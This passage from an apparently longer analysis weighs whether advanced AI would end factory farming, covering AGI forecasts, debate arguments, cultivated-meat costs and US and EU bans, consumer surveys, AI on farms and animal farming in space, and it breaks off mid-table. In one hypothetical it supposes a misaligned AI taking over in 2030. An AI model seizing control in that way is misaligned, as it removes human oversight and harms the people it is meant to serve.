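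Part of Eckerström Liedholm's reasoning is also out of date. He thought AGI was about five to 25 years away. He relied on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave even odds of a general AI system by 2032, and on two surveys. The median date was 2030 in a survey of 421 people from the AI forecasting community, and 2047 in a 2023 survey of some 1,700 AI researchers. The November 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Sentinel are for earlier dates than all of these. Eckerström Liedholm believes an earlier arrival is worse for animals because people have less time to widen their concern before AI fixes their values. By his argument, the newer forecasts should lower his estimate to below 30%, though he gives no formula for how far.

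Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate who now describes himself as an AI alignment researcher, agrees with Dickens's 70% estimate but denies that it makes separate work for animals unnecessary. He says that many people who work on AI safety think there is about a 70% chance that AI will go well for humans, and are terrified by the other 30%. He argues that they should react the same way to a 30% chance of disaster for animals. According to *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, he thinks even a 10% chance would justify trying to reduce it.

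Suppose AI has a 70% chance of going well for people and, if it does, a 70% chance of also going well for animals. The chance that it goes well for both is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Adding one percentage point to either number raises that to 49.7%, so for someone who wants both outcomes, a point gained for animals is worth as much as a point gained for people. Raising the first number also has value on its own, because a future that goes well only for people is better for them than extinction. But hardly anyone works on the second, so a point there may take much less work to gain.

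### What causes a good outcome and what merely accompanies it

Peter Wildeford, voting near the middle in Tremlett's debate, said the statement could mean two things. On a causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. He doubted this, because he expected AI to learn mostly by imitating the human values of about 2025, after which the fate of animals would depend on how human morality happened to develop. On an evidential reading, if we learned only that things had gone well for humans, by whatever means, we should expect them to have gone well for animals too. He found this more plausible, because such a world would probably have had explosive growth and rapid technical progress, and factory farming would fit badly into a society that was mostly digital or spread through space. He still thought the end of factory farming was far from guaranteed.

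For judging futures, the evidential reading is the relevant one. If animals did well in nearly every future that was good for people, a test of human welfare would serve for both, much as a doctor can treat fever as a sign of infection without thinking that it causes the infection. At 70%, the human test is a poor substitute for a separate one, because thirty of every hundred futures that passed it would be bad for animals, and it would miss all thirty. Even if the two outcomes always coincided, a separate criterion for animals would be redundant, since it would never change a verdict, but it would not be mistaken.

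The causal reading matters more for choosing what to work on, as Buhler's comparison with misaligned AI shows. Suppose people keep control of AI, grow rich and close the last factory farm in 2080. Survival and abolition would then occur together, and abolition would still spare the animals that would otherwise have been farmed afterwards. But if a misaligned AI had taken over in 2030, the farms would probably have closed fifty years sooner, so the abolition cannot be credited to work on AI safety, as Buhler told another participant in Tremlett's debate.

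### Buhler's case for suspending judgment

Buhler developed this point into a longer argument about whether reducing the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI is good for animals. Saving humanity adds to the suffering of farmed animals, even if people later abolish animal farming, because the farms run in the meantime. Human survival is therefore good for animals overall only if it improves the lives of wild animals enough to outweigh the suffering on farms.

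He considers four ways that might happen and thinks we cannot presume any of them. People might create vast numbers of happy animals on other worlds, but anyone that benevolent would more likely create happy humans or digital minds. A catastrophe that killed humanity might also wipe out wildlife, but preventing it helps animals only if their lives are worth having. People might deliberately improve life in the wild, but few may want to, and their efforts could backfire. Economic growth might shrink wild populations by accident, which would be good if most wild lives are bad. One defender of that last idea was about 65% confident in it. Buhler replies that the argument gives no reason to prefer 65% to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion.

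He adds that the number of wild animals does not settle the matter, which depends on how many of them people would help and by how much. If farms kept 31 billion land animals alive at any one time for another fifty years, those animals would live a total of roughly 1.5 trillion years in bad conditions. To make up for that by helping wild birds, of which there may be 100 to 400 billion, people would have to improve every wild bird's life by as much as farming had worsened each farmed animal's, for roughly four to 16 years. A civilisation with advanced AI might do that much or far more, or it might never try.

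Buhler thinks there are serious considerations on both sides of whether saving humanity is bad for animals, that everyone has probably missed some, and that the judgment needed to weigh them is no better than chance. He therefore does not conclude that it is bad. *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week* calls this *equipollence*, the sceptic's skill of balancing arguments so evenly that the reader cannot favour either side.

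Buhler's argument is persuasive against people who support AI safety because they think it obviously helps every sentient being, but it is less persuasive as a reason to have no view at all. Other participants in Tremlett's debate faced the same uncertainty and still leaned one way because of the size of the possible outcomes. One gave even odds at every step and came out slightly negative, because the worst case for wild animals, the spread of life to other planets, was so much larger than anything at stake on farms. Buhler could fairly object that such a calculation merely hides the guesses behind it, but treating the considerations as evenly balanced is also a guess.

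### Effects that may not outlast the transition

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI and not animals, expressed a narrower scepticism in 2025. The advocacy group Anima International had asked them how advanced AI should change its work, and they offered rough notes from a two- or three-day sprint. They expected little about the world to look the same by 2035, and argued that advocates should treat most of their current work as having roughly zero effect after that shift.

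Their example is a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. Once AI has transformed the economy, there may be no McDonald's, cages or eggs. An advocate who expects the promise to hold for ten years should therefore count only the benefit to hens over those ten years. One estimate of the value of Anima International's campaigns in Poland had assumed that corporate promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Vaintrob and West made a crude allowance for AI, the median fell to nine.

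Vaintrob and West argue that an action whose consequences nobody can foresee is about as likely to do harm as good, so a tiny chance of affecting trillions of future animals should not outweigh a certain benefit to a few million hens. Teaching an AI to object to cruelty on farms, for example, could do harm if animal farming was going to die out anyway, because an AI with fixed ideas about how to treat hens might keep some farms going in a gentler form.

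Their answer rests on an expected-value calculation. If an action has a probability *p* of helping *X* animals and otherwise harms the same number equally, its expected effect is (2*p* − 1) × *X*. When *p* is exactly 50%, the expected effect is zero, however large *X* is. But when *p* is 50.1% and *X* is a trillion, the action has the same expected effect as certainly helping two billion animals. The result therefore depends heavily on whether anybody can justify 50.1% over 50%. Vaintrob and West ask for a specific reason that an advocate can put into words before they will count any effect beyond the transition.

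One reader thought that zero was too low and sketched six versions of the year 2050. In one, no biological humans were left. The egg promise kept some value in three others, where McDonald's survived a radically changed world, AI mattered about as much as the internet, or AGI never arrived. The authors replied that even futures that sound normal are probably stranger than people imagine, and that they objected only to assuming the promise would keep its value. This is more defensible than discounting the promise to zero, and it allows exceptions.

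Vaintrob and West themselves name one possible lock-in. American law instructs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, and parts of US law might well survive the transition. If AI systems kept enforcing a rule like that, farms could continue raising animals after everyone had stopped eating them. Vaintrob and West think looking for such lock-ins is the most promising work on animals in the long run, though they knew of no concrete opportunity ready for funding.

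### Judging outcomes and choosing actions

Vaintrob and West discount what an advocate can claim to achieve, not how much an animal's suffering in 2100 matters compared with a hen's today. Someone can accept the whole discount and still say that the transition has failed if it ends with permanent factory farms. A doctor in 1750 could not know whether bleeding a feverish patient would help, but the patient's recovery was still the right standard for judging the treatment. Doctors eventually learned to stop bleeding patients for fever by comparing results against that standard.

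Buhler's argument relies on such a standard. He can say that human survival makes things worse for farmed animals only because he already counts factory farming as bad for them. He doubts that anyone can add up all the effects of AI safety work, on farms and in the wild, over centuries. But a person in 2080 could check whether the sheds were still full without that total, by counting the animals and looking at how they lived.

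The sceptics' doubts are more serious for wild animals. Someone in 2080 could find that human activity had halved the number of wild fish and still not know whether this was good, and waiting to see what happens would not help her decide. Until scientists know whether such lives are worth living, we can use a criterion to condemn a future in which people recklessly multiply wild lives, but not to judge confidently one in which wild populations merely rise or fall.

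The criterion can sometimes guide action too. A law that permanently obliges the government to support animal farming is dangerous, and we can see this without predicting the economy of 2080. The law is harmful if farming would otherwise have ended, and pointless if people would have kept farming anyway. Adding an expiry date would have little downside in either case. Whether to slow AI down for the animals' sake is much harder to decide, because a delay would give people time to widen their concern but would also keep today's farms running longer.

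## Whether animal farming would survive advanced AI

Whether chickens are still factory farmed in 2080 may depend on whether producing chicken meat still requires them. Many people who expect advanced AI to end factory farming think it will do so through cultivated meat. Most of the numerical estimates in the debate combine a guess about whether AI can make cultivated meat cheap with a guess about whether people will then eat it. Dickens's thesis that no plausible world has both transformative AI and factory farms, however, does not depend on any single invention.

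### Meat from a tank

Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (June 2026) describes how companies make cultivated meat. They take a few cells from an animal and develop a *cell line*, a population of cells that can keep dividing. The cells multiply in a *bioreactor*, a sterile steel tank that keeps them warm and supplied with oxygen and *growth medium*, a liquid containing nutrients and the proteins that trigger growth. Companies then get the cells to turn into muscle and fat. Mince and nuggets need little more than this, but a steak or a chicken breast also needs a *scaffold*, an edible structure on which the cells line up as they do in real muscle. Companies still find these *whole cuts* harder and more expensive to make.

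Growth medium accounts for roughly 55% to 95% of the running costs of producing cultivated meat. Producers used to rely on serum from the blood of unborn calves, which is expensive, varies from batch to batch and keeps cultivated meat dependent on slaughter. At least six companies now have approval for products made without it. Medium has also become much cheaper. Meatly, which makes pet food, says it pays 22 pence a litre, and Clever Carnivore claims 7 US cents. The cost of the medium also depends on how many litres are needed per kilogram of meat. For example, 30 litres at 30 cents each would cost $9, while 10 litres at 60 cents each would cost $6.

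Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute to promote alternatives to conventional meat, thinks the science is in good shape and that the industry mainly lacks money and clear regulation. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost €250,000 for 142 grams. Mosa Meat says it has since cut its costs by a factor of 100,000. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, converts this to about €8 a pound. That is close to the retail price of beef but far above that of chicken. However, companies that need investors have a reason to be optimistic. A widely cited 2021 analysis put the cost of large-scale production at $37 a kilogram, roughly double Mosa's figure.

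Large tanks are harder to run than small ones, because oxygen spreads unevenly and stirring can damage the cells. The world also has very few of them. According to one analysis that Rethink Priorities cites, growing 0.3% of the meat projected for 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. At the same productivity, replacing all of it would take about 3,700 to 15,000 times that capacity. Tanks are getting cheaper, and Meatly has tested one that cost £12,500 when £250,000 would have been typical. Building a factory is still financially risky. Believer Meats won US approval and built a plant that could make 12 million kilograms a year, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, allegedly still owing $34 million for the construction. Investment in cultivated meat fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025.

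News from November 2026 supported both optimists and pessimists. *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production* (Fox, 2026) reported that Upside Foods had expanded its sales of cultivated chicken in California after its capacity grew greatly and its costs fell. In the same month, The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) reported that high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of scaling up had driven investors away.

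AI is well suited to many of the technical problems in producing cultivated meat. For example, if a company can run only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments on growth medium, software can pick the 100 likely to be most informative. Rethink Priorities found few companies doing this, partly because data are scarce and companies keep them secret. It also found that AI helps least with bans and public distrust. These conclusions cover about five years and assume that transformative AI does not arrive in that time. An AI that could run its own laboratories and direct the building of factories would overcome much of the shortage of data and engineers. Cells would still take days to grow, and somebody would have to want the AI to work on meat. But the main doubts about advanced AI concern what happens once cultivated meat is cheap.

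### Permission to sell it

At a conference in March 2026, most of a panel of company leaders chose fast approval over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a huge fall in the cost of growth medium. Regulators typically approve one product made in one way, so an improved recipe can require a new application. Upside's cultivated California chicken is a second-generation product, and the Japanese site Framtiden (2026) reported that it had to be cleared by both the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture. Approval takes two and a half years, and Rethink Priorities guesses that it would take 6 to 12 months less if AI halved the time needed to prepare and review applications. Understaffed agencies, political delays and the need for a human to sign the decision would account for much of the remaining time.

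Some places ban the product, so no application can succeed there. Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026) reports that eight US states restrict its sale or manufacture, five of them permanently. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, by Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, gives the end dates for the other three.

| Place | Status in 2026 | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska | Banned | None |
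| Indiana | Banned | 30 June 2027 |
| Texas | Sale banned | 1 September 2027 |
| South Dakota | Banned from 1 July 2026 | 30 June 2031 |
| Louisiana | Ban passed but not in force | None |
| Italy, Hungary | Banned | None |
| Romania | Ban proposed | – |
| Rest of the European Union | No product approved | – |

Louisiana's ban takes effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional (National Agricultural Law Center, 2026). A case from Florida or Texas may eventually reach the court. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend Florida's ban. Upside had argued that federal law on poultry inspection overrides the ban, but the appeals court thought this argument unlikely to succeed because the ban doesn't tell Upside how to make its chicken. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*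 (2026), a lower court still has to decide whether the ban unlawfully discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban* (2026) reports that a Texas judge let a similar claim go ahead in January 2026. The companies have since taken that case to an appeals court too. A Supreme Court ruling on trade could strike down several bans at once or bring Louisiana's into force.

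Not all opponents of cultivated meat want to ban it permanently. South Dakota's governor said he would not eat it, but he vetoed a permanent ban because he thought it wrong to outlaw a lawful, federally regulated food. He then signed a five-year ban, which carries up to 30 days in jail, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*. Williams recommends this kind of expiry date for laws that may turn out to be mistaken. If lock-in came in 2028, it could preserve South Dakota's ban and the five permanent ones, while the temporary bans in Indiana and Texas might already have lapsed.

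In the European Union, opponents could keep cultivated meat off the market without passing a ban. Member states vote on each new food, and four or more countries with over 35% of the EU's population can block approval. In January 2024 France, Italy, Austria and 11 other countries formally expressed concern about the safety of cultivated meat. France, Italy, Austria, Hungary and Romania together have about 37% of the population, so those five could block approval if they all voted no, though expressing concern doesn't commit a country to doing so. If the EU did approve a product, its maker could challenge national bans under the rules of the single market. Italy has already passed a ban, but it may be unenforceable because the government failed to notify the EU properly.

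About 21.5% of Americans live in states that ban cultivated meat. In the other states, companies can sell any product that federal regulators clear, and none of these laws applies in China or Brazil. The bans are a real obstacle, but they would have to spread much further to preserve animal farming by themselves.

### An 11% chance, and why it may be too low

A post written for the debate week of March 2026 shows how quickly such obstacles add up. It gives each step an example probability: 95% that AI solves the science, 85% that companies can manufacture at scale affordably, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the result. The chance that all five happen is

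0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

The post offers these numbers as an example and not as a forecast. It also warns that multiplying them treats the steps as independent, as if success at one made success at the next no more likely. That is a poor assumption if AI transforms government, work and daily life all at once, because regulators, politicians and shoppers would all change together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an upheaval, and that it affects the last three steps as follows:

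| Step | With an upheaval | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators speed up | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Political opposition eases | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Consumers accept the product | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The averages are the same as in the example, but all three steps succeed 61% of the time with an upheaval and almost never without one. The overall chance that all three succeed is about 30%. Including the science and the manufacturing lowers it to about 25%, which is still more than double the original figure. However closely the steps are linked, the result can't exceed 40%, the probability of the least likely step.

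Success at one step could also make success at another less likely. Cheap cultivated meat would threaten farmers in a way that an expensive novelty does not, so lower production costs might lead to more bans. But failure at one step need not be permanent, since a legislature can repeal a ban ten years later. The 11% is therefore closer to the chance that every step succeeds quickly than to the chance that cultivated meat ever succeeds.

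In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, Bentham's Bulldog gives an 80% chance that people find a way to make meat without farming animals and a 70% chance that it then displaces factory farming, for an overall chance of 56%. A reply on the same forum as the debate week keeps the 80% but lowers the 70% to 40%, for 32% overall. If people were certain to find such a method, the two estimates would be further apart, at 70% and 40%.

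They also define success differently. In the reply, success means that most of the world's meat is cultivated or made by some other method that uses no living animals. If people ate three times as much meat as they do now and 60% of it was made without animals, farms would still produce 20% more than they do today. So if the reply's other assumptions are right, the chance that factory farming ends this way is below 32%. The reply also assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. Some people who work on AI safety expect biological humans to become a small minority among digital minds, which would not need meat.

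### What people say they would eat

The dispute is over how consumers would behave, and nobody has been able to observe much of that behaviour yet. Researchers rely on surveys instead, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Bentham's Bulldog reports, without giving a sample size, that most people in the US and UK say they would try cultivated meat but only about 13% would prefer it to ordinary meat. The share who would try it is a weak guide to sales, because someone who tries a food once may never buy it again. The share who would prefer it is too strict a measure, because a product can sell well without being people's favourite. Suppose that 13% prefer cultivated chicken, 50% don't care and 37% insist on ordinary chicken. The 50% would eat whichever was cheaper or already on the menu.

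Many respondents also know little about cultivated meat. In a 2024 poll of American adults, only 27% called themselves "very" or "somewhat" familiar with it, even after the pollsters had explained the idea. Surveys found that 23% of people in Greece were familiar with it, compared with 61% in the Netherlands. Among American consumers who were unlikely to try it, 37% said they preferred conventional meat, 36% thought cultivated meat wasn't natural, 26% would rather help farmers and 25% expected to dislike the taste or texture. Better technology could win over the people worried about taste, but it would do little for those who object to food technology itself. Rethink Priorities cites a meta-analysis that found that wariness of food technology strongly predicts rejection.

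Survey choices can differ a lot from purchases. In a study of meals that did not include cultivated meat, 59% of hypothetical choices were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. This gap is a reason for caution about optimistic predictions for cultivated meat. In another experiment, though, tasters ate two ordinary beef burgers and rated the one they believed was cultivated above the one they knew was ordinary. The idea of cultivated meat did not put these people off and may even have improved the taste.

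Surveys can't show what people will do once a product has been in every shop for 20 years, or what their children will eat. Bentham's Bulldog points out that few people saw much use for computers before they had one. Surveys also can't establish how many animals would be spared. Cultivated chicken could sell well without closing any chicken sheds if it mainly replaced lentils and veggie burgers. There is some evidence for this, since the people interested in cultivated meat overlap considerably with those interested in plant-based meat.

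Religious rules add another uncertainty. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists compliance with halal rules among the main remaining hurdles, along with safety and trust. A clear ruling from religious authorities, for or against cultivated meat, could matter more to the world's nearly two billion Muslims than a lower price.

### Whether whole animals must lose on cost

The economic case against animal farming begins with wasted feed. A chicken uses much of its feed to stay warm, walk about and grow feathers and bones, while cells grown in a tank do none of this. If robots made labour and buildings almost free, feed would be the main remaining cost, and meat grown from cells would be cheaper than meat from whole animals.

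Suppose, with invented numbers, that feed costs 25 cents a kilogram, and that producing a kilogram of meat takes four kilograms of feed for a chicken but only two kilograms' worth of nutrients for cells in a tank. The feed then costs $1 and the nutrients cost 50 cents. But a chicken can digest maize and soybeans, whereas a company has to refine crops into sterile sugars and amino acids before cells can use them. If refining doubles the cost of the nutrients, they cost as much as the chicken's feed.

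Cultivated meat's advantage also varies by species. Cattle turn feed into meat very inefficiently, but shrimps need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain. Cultivated meat is therefore likely to outcompete beef first and shrimp last, if ever. Replacing beef spares the fewest animals per tonne, because a tonne of beef comes from about four or five cattle, a tonne of chicken from several hundred birds and a tonne of shrimps from tens of thousands of animals. Cultivated beef could transform the beef industry and barely change the number of animals on farms, unless it was cheap enough to draw people away from chicken as well.

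Those who expect farms to survive add that AI will make livestock cheaper too, through better breeding, automated sheds and cheaper buildings. Conventional producers have more money and data than their rivals. Rethink Priorities suspects that AI will still help cultivated meat more, because cultivated meat has more unsolved technical problems, but says it can't prove this.

Sceptics also argue that price may stop mattering. A family that eats 100 kilograms of meat a year would save $50 by switching to cultivated meat if it cost 50 cents a kilogram less than conventional meat. A family too rich to notice $50 could eat whichever it preferred, and the surveys give no reason to assume that this would be cultivated meat.

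Timing may therefore matter as much as the final price. If cultivated meat becomes cheap while most people still need to limit their spending on food, millions could get used to it and raise children who consider it normal. If incomes rise sharply first, people may buy far more conventional meat, and the farms that supply it will have more money and more customers to protect.

This argument about wealth applies more to shoppers than to companies. A firm that sells a billion kilograms of nuggets a year would save $500 million by switching to cultivated meat, however rich its customers were, and would also avoid bird flu. Some optimists expect large meat companies to support cultivated meat for reasons like these. The most likely result may be that cultivated meat is used for canteen meals, nuggets and pet food, while farms still supply the roasts and steaks that people buy partly because they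 came from an animal. If farms kept only a fifth of their current trade, people would still slaughter about 17.6 billion land animals a year.

### AI inside the sheds

The farms that remain will change. Sensors can detect illness in individual animals, as jlmasterson hopes. But disease is one of the few limits on how closely a farm can pack its animals, so catching infections early also makes crowding less risky.

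Better monitoring, like slightly larger cages, can improve each animal's life and still leave more suffering overall. If it makes each life 20% less bad, total suffering falls only if the number of animals grows by less than 25%. If lower costs raise the number by 30%, total suffering is 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04 times what it was. The claim that farm animals have never been healthier could therefore be true even as total suffering rises.

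AI-assisted breeding could improve or worsen animal welfare, depending on which traits breeders select for. A program that predicts from a chick's genes how fast it will grow can also predict whether it will be able to walk. For decades, breeders selected broilers mainly for growth. Campaigners have since persuaded some Western companies to accept slower-growing breeds. AI could speed up breeding towards whichever goal buyers and laws reward.

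Automation would spare people from grim and dangerous jobs. It would also ease pressure on the industry, because farms would no longer struggle to find workers and would have fewer employees who could report cruelty. Cameras could record far more than any employee sees, but the company would own the recordings. Automated farms could be easier to police than any farm today if the law gave inspectors access to those recordings, but might otherwise be the hardest to police.

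The greatest danger may come from aquaculture. Rethink Priorities expects that AI could solve the remaining problems in fish farming and make it profitable to farm new species. Farms already kill more finfish than land animals, and each new species would add animals whose needs scientists barely understand. Sensors and better breeding could reduce suffering where buyers or laws require it, but elsewhere AI will probably increase suffering, mostly by increasing the number of animals farmed.

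### Farms without diners

Even perfect cultivated meat would not replace other animal products, such as eggs and milk, so it would not help laying hens or dairy cows. Other inventions might help them. Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026) reports that the company New Culture has won California's approval to make mozzarella without animal milk. Louisiana has already passed a ban on such dairy proteins, and that ban depends on the same Supreme Court ruling as the state's ban on cultivated meat.

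People also keep animals for fur, silk, medical materials and research, and breed them as pets. Demand for some of these could grow. If AI halved the number of animals each biological study needs but made ten times as many studies possible, laboratories would use five times as many animals. Surgeons might want pigs as a source of organs, unless engineers learned to grow organs directly. Engineers are also experimenting with remote-controlled insects. Most of these uses involve far fewer animals than food does, but a ban on farming animals for meat would not cover them.

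Laws could also keep farms open after people stopped wanting the meat, as Vaintrob and West feared the American law on surplus purchases might. This would happen only if the government kept paying and nobody with the power to repeal the law cared enough to do so. Wealth makes this easier, because an expense that is tiny compared with the economy attracts little attention. But a programme that buys surpluses only supplements ordinary demand, and it would have to become much larger to replace that demand entirely.

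Subsidies seem a more likely way for farms to survive. One reader of the March 2026 post predicted that protests by European farmers would lead governments to delay cultivated meat, and then to pay farmers to carry on once bans became hard to defend. Politicians often find it easier to spend money than to close an industry, and AI would give them more money to spend. The reader expected the payments to end gradually as people stopped wanting to work on the worst farms. Automation would weaken that pressure, since a farm run by robots doesn't need people willing to work there.

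### Farms that became humane

Factory farming could disappear while animal farming survives. Some buyers will always want meat from an animal, and many of them already like to imagine that the animal lived on a pasture. A rich society could afford to raise animals that way.

Space is not the main obstacle, at least for chickens. Farms hold about 10 billion broilers at a time. If they switched to birds that grew half as fast, they would need about 20 billion to produce as much meat. Giving each bird four square metres outdoors would take about 80,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Austria. The birds would need more feed and protection from foxes and parasites, but robots could do much of the work, and the overall cost would be small for a society with advanced AI.

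It is less clear whether anyone would insist on paying for humane farming. People who distrust new foods might welcome traditional breeds and open fields, yet some of them vote against welfare laws for political reasons rather than because of the cost. Labels could mislead shoppers about farms they never see. Rising demand for meat could also make the farms larger until they stopped being humane. Still, humane farming could allow animal farming to outlast the AI transition without the suffering that makes factory farming so bad, and the estimates of 56% and 32% leave out this possibility.

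### Observations that could settle it

The first useful evidence may come from restaurants and canteens in California. Researchers could offer cultivated and ordinary chicken at the same price, label both honestly, and record what people order on their first and tenth visits. If most regular customers chose the cultivated version, 70% would look like a better estimate than 40%, but if only a few did, even after years of familiarity, 40% would look too high. Researchers would also need to check whether sales of ordinary chicken fell, because customers could be buying cultivated meat instead of beans.

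Independent accountants could settle much of the argument about the cost of cultivated meat by publishing what a full-size factory spends per kilogram, including growth medium, energy and construction. If cultivated meat costs less than chicken as well as beef, the number of farmed animals could fall substantially.

Indiana's ban on cultivated meat expires on 30 June 2027, and Texas's on 1 September 2027, unless legislators renew them. EU member states will vote on a cultivated meat product if one passes the safety assessment. If the bans lapse and the EU vote succeeds, opposition will look like a passing reaction to a new food. If legislators renew the bans just as cultivated meat becomes cheap, the fear that its success provokes resistance will look justified.

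Inspectors could compare deaths, lameness and crowding on farms before and after AI systems arrive, and also count the animals, since falling death rates alone would not show that suffering had fallen.

The most decisive evidence would come from a rich country where cultivated chicken was legal, familiar, as good as conventional chicken and clearly cheaper. If chicken slaughter there collapsed within ten years, the case for expecting factory farming to survive advanced AI would be very weak. If slaughter kept rising, cost could no longer explain why factory farming persisted, and probably only a change in what people wanted or what the law allowed would end it.

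## Whether farms and wild nature would be taken into space

A chicken farm on Earth has free air and cheap water. On the Moon, people would have to supply both, along with the feed, and dispose of the manure. If only cost mattered, settlers would leave animals behind even if farming continued on Earth. But they might take animals anyway, for food or because they miss nature. Some ways of spreading life into space also wouldn't require settlers.

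| Route | Who might want it | What it needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms in settlements | Crews and settlers who want fresh protein | Tanks or trays, feed, water and power | Crops and cultivated meat that need less room |
| Terraformed planets | People who want to live under an open sky | A planet's worth of air and water, and decades to millions of years | Built habitats, which offer more land sooner |
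| Parks in built habitats | Settlers who want to walk among trees | Large rotating structures, soil and constant care | Too few biological people in space, or designers who leave animals out |
| Directed panspermia | People who think life is valuable in itself | A cheap probe, and a lifeless planet that nobody disturbs for millions of years | A treaty, or later settlers who use the planet for something else |
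| Simulated animals | Historians, biologists and makers of virtual worlds | Enormous computing power, and digital minds that can feel | Shortcuts that only look like animals |

### Sea bass and mealworms

The best-known plan for a farm off Earth is Lunar Hatch, a French programme supported by the national space agency, CNES, and the ocean research institute Ifremer. Its leader, the marine biologist Cyrille Przybyla, wants to launch fertilised sea bass eggs, let them hatch on the way and raise the fish in tanks at a lunar base. Eggs are much cheaper to send than fish. According to the University of Montpellier's *From the Sea to the Moon*, 200 eggs fit in a ten-centimetre cube, while 200 adults would need more than a cubic metre.

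*Sea bass in space* (Willsher, 2025) reports the team's calculation that 200 fish would give the first crew of seven astronauts two portions each a week for 16 weeks. The tanks would use water from ice in craters at the Moon's poles. Microalgae would grow on the fish's waste water and feed bivalves or zooplankton, while shrimps and worms would eat the faeces and then be fed to the fish. A working system would therefore contain many more animals than the crew would eat.

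The team has shaken eggs as hard as a Soyuz launch would, and 162 of them hatched, the same result as in the unshaken group. Spinning eggs at up to five times Earth's gravity did not reduce hatching either. Radiation is more worrying. Przybyla, Babut and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of neutron exposure on the embryonic development of European sea bass*, used a particle accelerator to give eggs the neutron doses they might receive on the International Space Station and on a trip to the Moon. The eggs hatched at the usual rate and the larvae's tissues looked normal, but their DNA was damaged. Nobody yet knows whether such larvae would grow into healthy adults.

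By April 2025 the team had done all the tests it could on the ground and was waiting for a place on a mission. On that first flight, researchers would only watch the young fish, then freeze them and bring them home. Przybyla also hopes for a place on a European lunar mission planned for 2032. A related Spanish-led project may fly sooner. ICM-CSIC's *SpaceGenFish will study aquaculture to produce fresh food for long-duration space missions* (2025) announced a 15-day experiment with fish in orbit, tentatively due to launch within a year of December 2025.

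The European Space Agency (ESA) is at an earlier stage with insects, which its *Insects on the space menu* (2025) describes as "not on the menu – yet". Fruit flies have bred in orbit, and the astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti took a cereal bar made with cricket flour on her 2022 mission. But past experiments lasted 50 days at most, too short for slower-growing species to complete their lives, so ESA and its partners are designing longer ones. House crickets and yellow mealworms are among the species researchers have used most. *Scientists are Teaching Shrimp to Eat in Microgravity for Future Moon Bases* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that researchers in Japan have watched crustaceans feed in simulated weightlessness and think the animals could join a food chain in space.

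These are small experiments. The world's fish farms kill 200 fish in about a twentieth of a second, at the rate given earlier. The space agencies are also working on growing crops on the Moon. NASA's *Crop production systems for the Moon Base* (2026) describes a prototype growth chamber, and Euronews' *DLR, NASA and CSA plan lunar greenhouse to grow vegetables for astronauts* (2026) reports a joint German, American and Canadian plan.

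Limited space and supplies have already shaped which animals researchers favor for space farming. The researchers described in Discover's *Yum! Silkworms Could Be the Next Astronaut Food* rejected chickens because they need too much room and feed and produce too much excrement, and fish because they are too sensitive to water conditions. They settled on silkworms. A scientist quoted in Baraniuk's *The Plan to Rear Fish on the Moon* (2021) prefers mussels and shrimps to sea bass because vertebrates take up a lot of space for the calories they provide.

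Producing the same amount of food from smaller animals takes more of them. The lunar crew would eat 224 portions of fish. If each portion were instead 100 grams of mealworms, at about a tenth of a gram each, the crew would eat 224,000 animals. The pressure to save mass could keep chickens off the Moon and still multiply the number of animals farmed there, though whether mealworms feel anything is an open question.

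### Tse's thousand trillion trillion

Yip Fai Tse, who has studied the use of AI in livestock farming with the philosopher Peter Singer, projects that people could farm and slaughter about a thousand trillion trillion (10²⁷) vertebrates if they settled the Solar System. He gets there as follows:

1. In about 2017, people slaughtered 172 billion farmed vertebrates a year, or 22.6 for each person alive. Over an average life of 72 years, that comes to about 1,600 per person.
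2. Tse guesses that settlers would most likely farm vertebrates at 10% of that rate, and gives this outcome a 10% chance. He counts no other outcome, so the expected rate is 1% of the 2017 rate, or 16 animals per lifetime.
3. He takes the expected number of human lives in a settled Solar System, 5 × 10²⁵, from the Future of Humanity Institute.

Multiplying 16 by 5 × 10²⁵ gives 8 × 10²⁶. Tse's table lists 8 × 10²⁷, ten times too high. For invertebrates, mostly shrimps and insects, he assumes half the 2017 rate and a 20% chance, which gives 6 × 10²⁸.

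The number of human lives matters far more than the slip. If each life lasts 72 years and the lives are spread evenly over the Sun's remaining five billion years or so, about 700 quadrillion people are alive at any time, nearly 90 million times the present population. The planets don't have nearly enough room for them, so Tse's projection depends on people building an immense number of artificial habitats around the Sun and living there in biological bodies. He accepts that the number of animals would be much smaller if most future people were digital, since digital people would have little reason to raise them.

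### Where 8 × 10⁴⁶ comes from

*Intergalactic Torture Chambers* contains a much larger figure for farmed land animals:

80 billion a year × 10¹² years × 1,000 planets per star × 10²¹ stars = 8 × 10⁴⁶

The number of stars is the low end of Toby Ord's estimate that people could reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The trillion years and the thousand planets are Bentham's Bulldog's own assumptions, and he justifies the number of planets on the grounds that planets could be built. More modest values would change the result as follows.

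| Input | Value used | More modest value | Result falls by a factor of |
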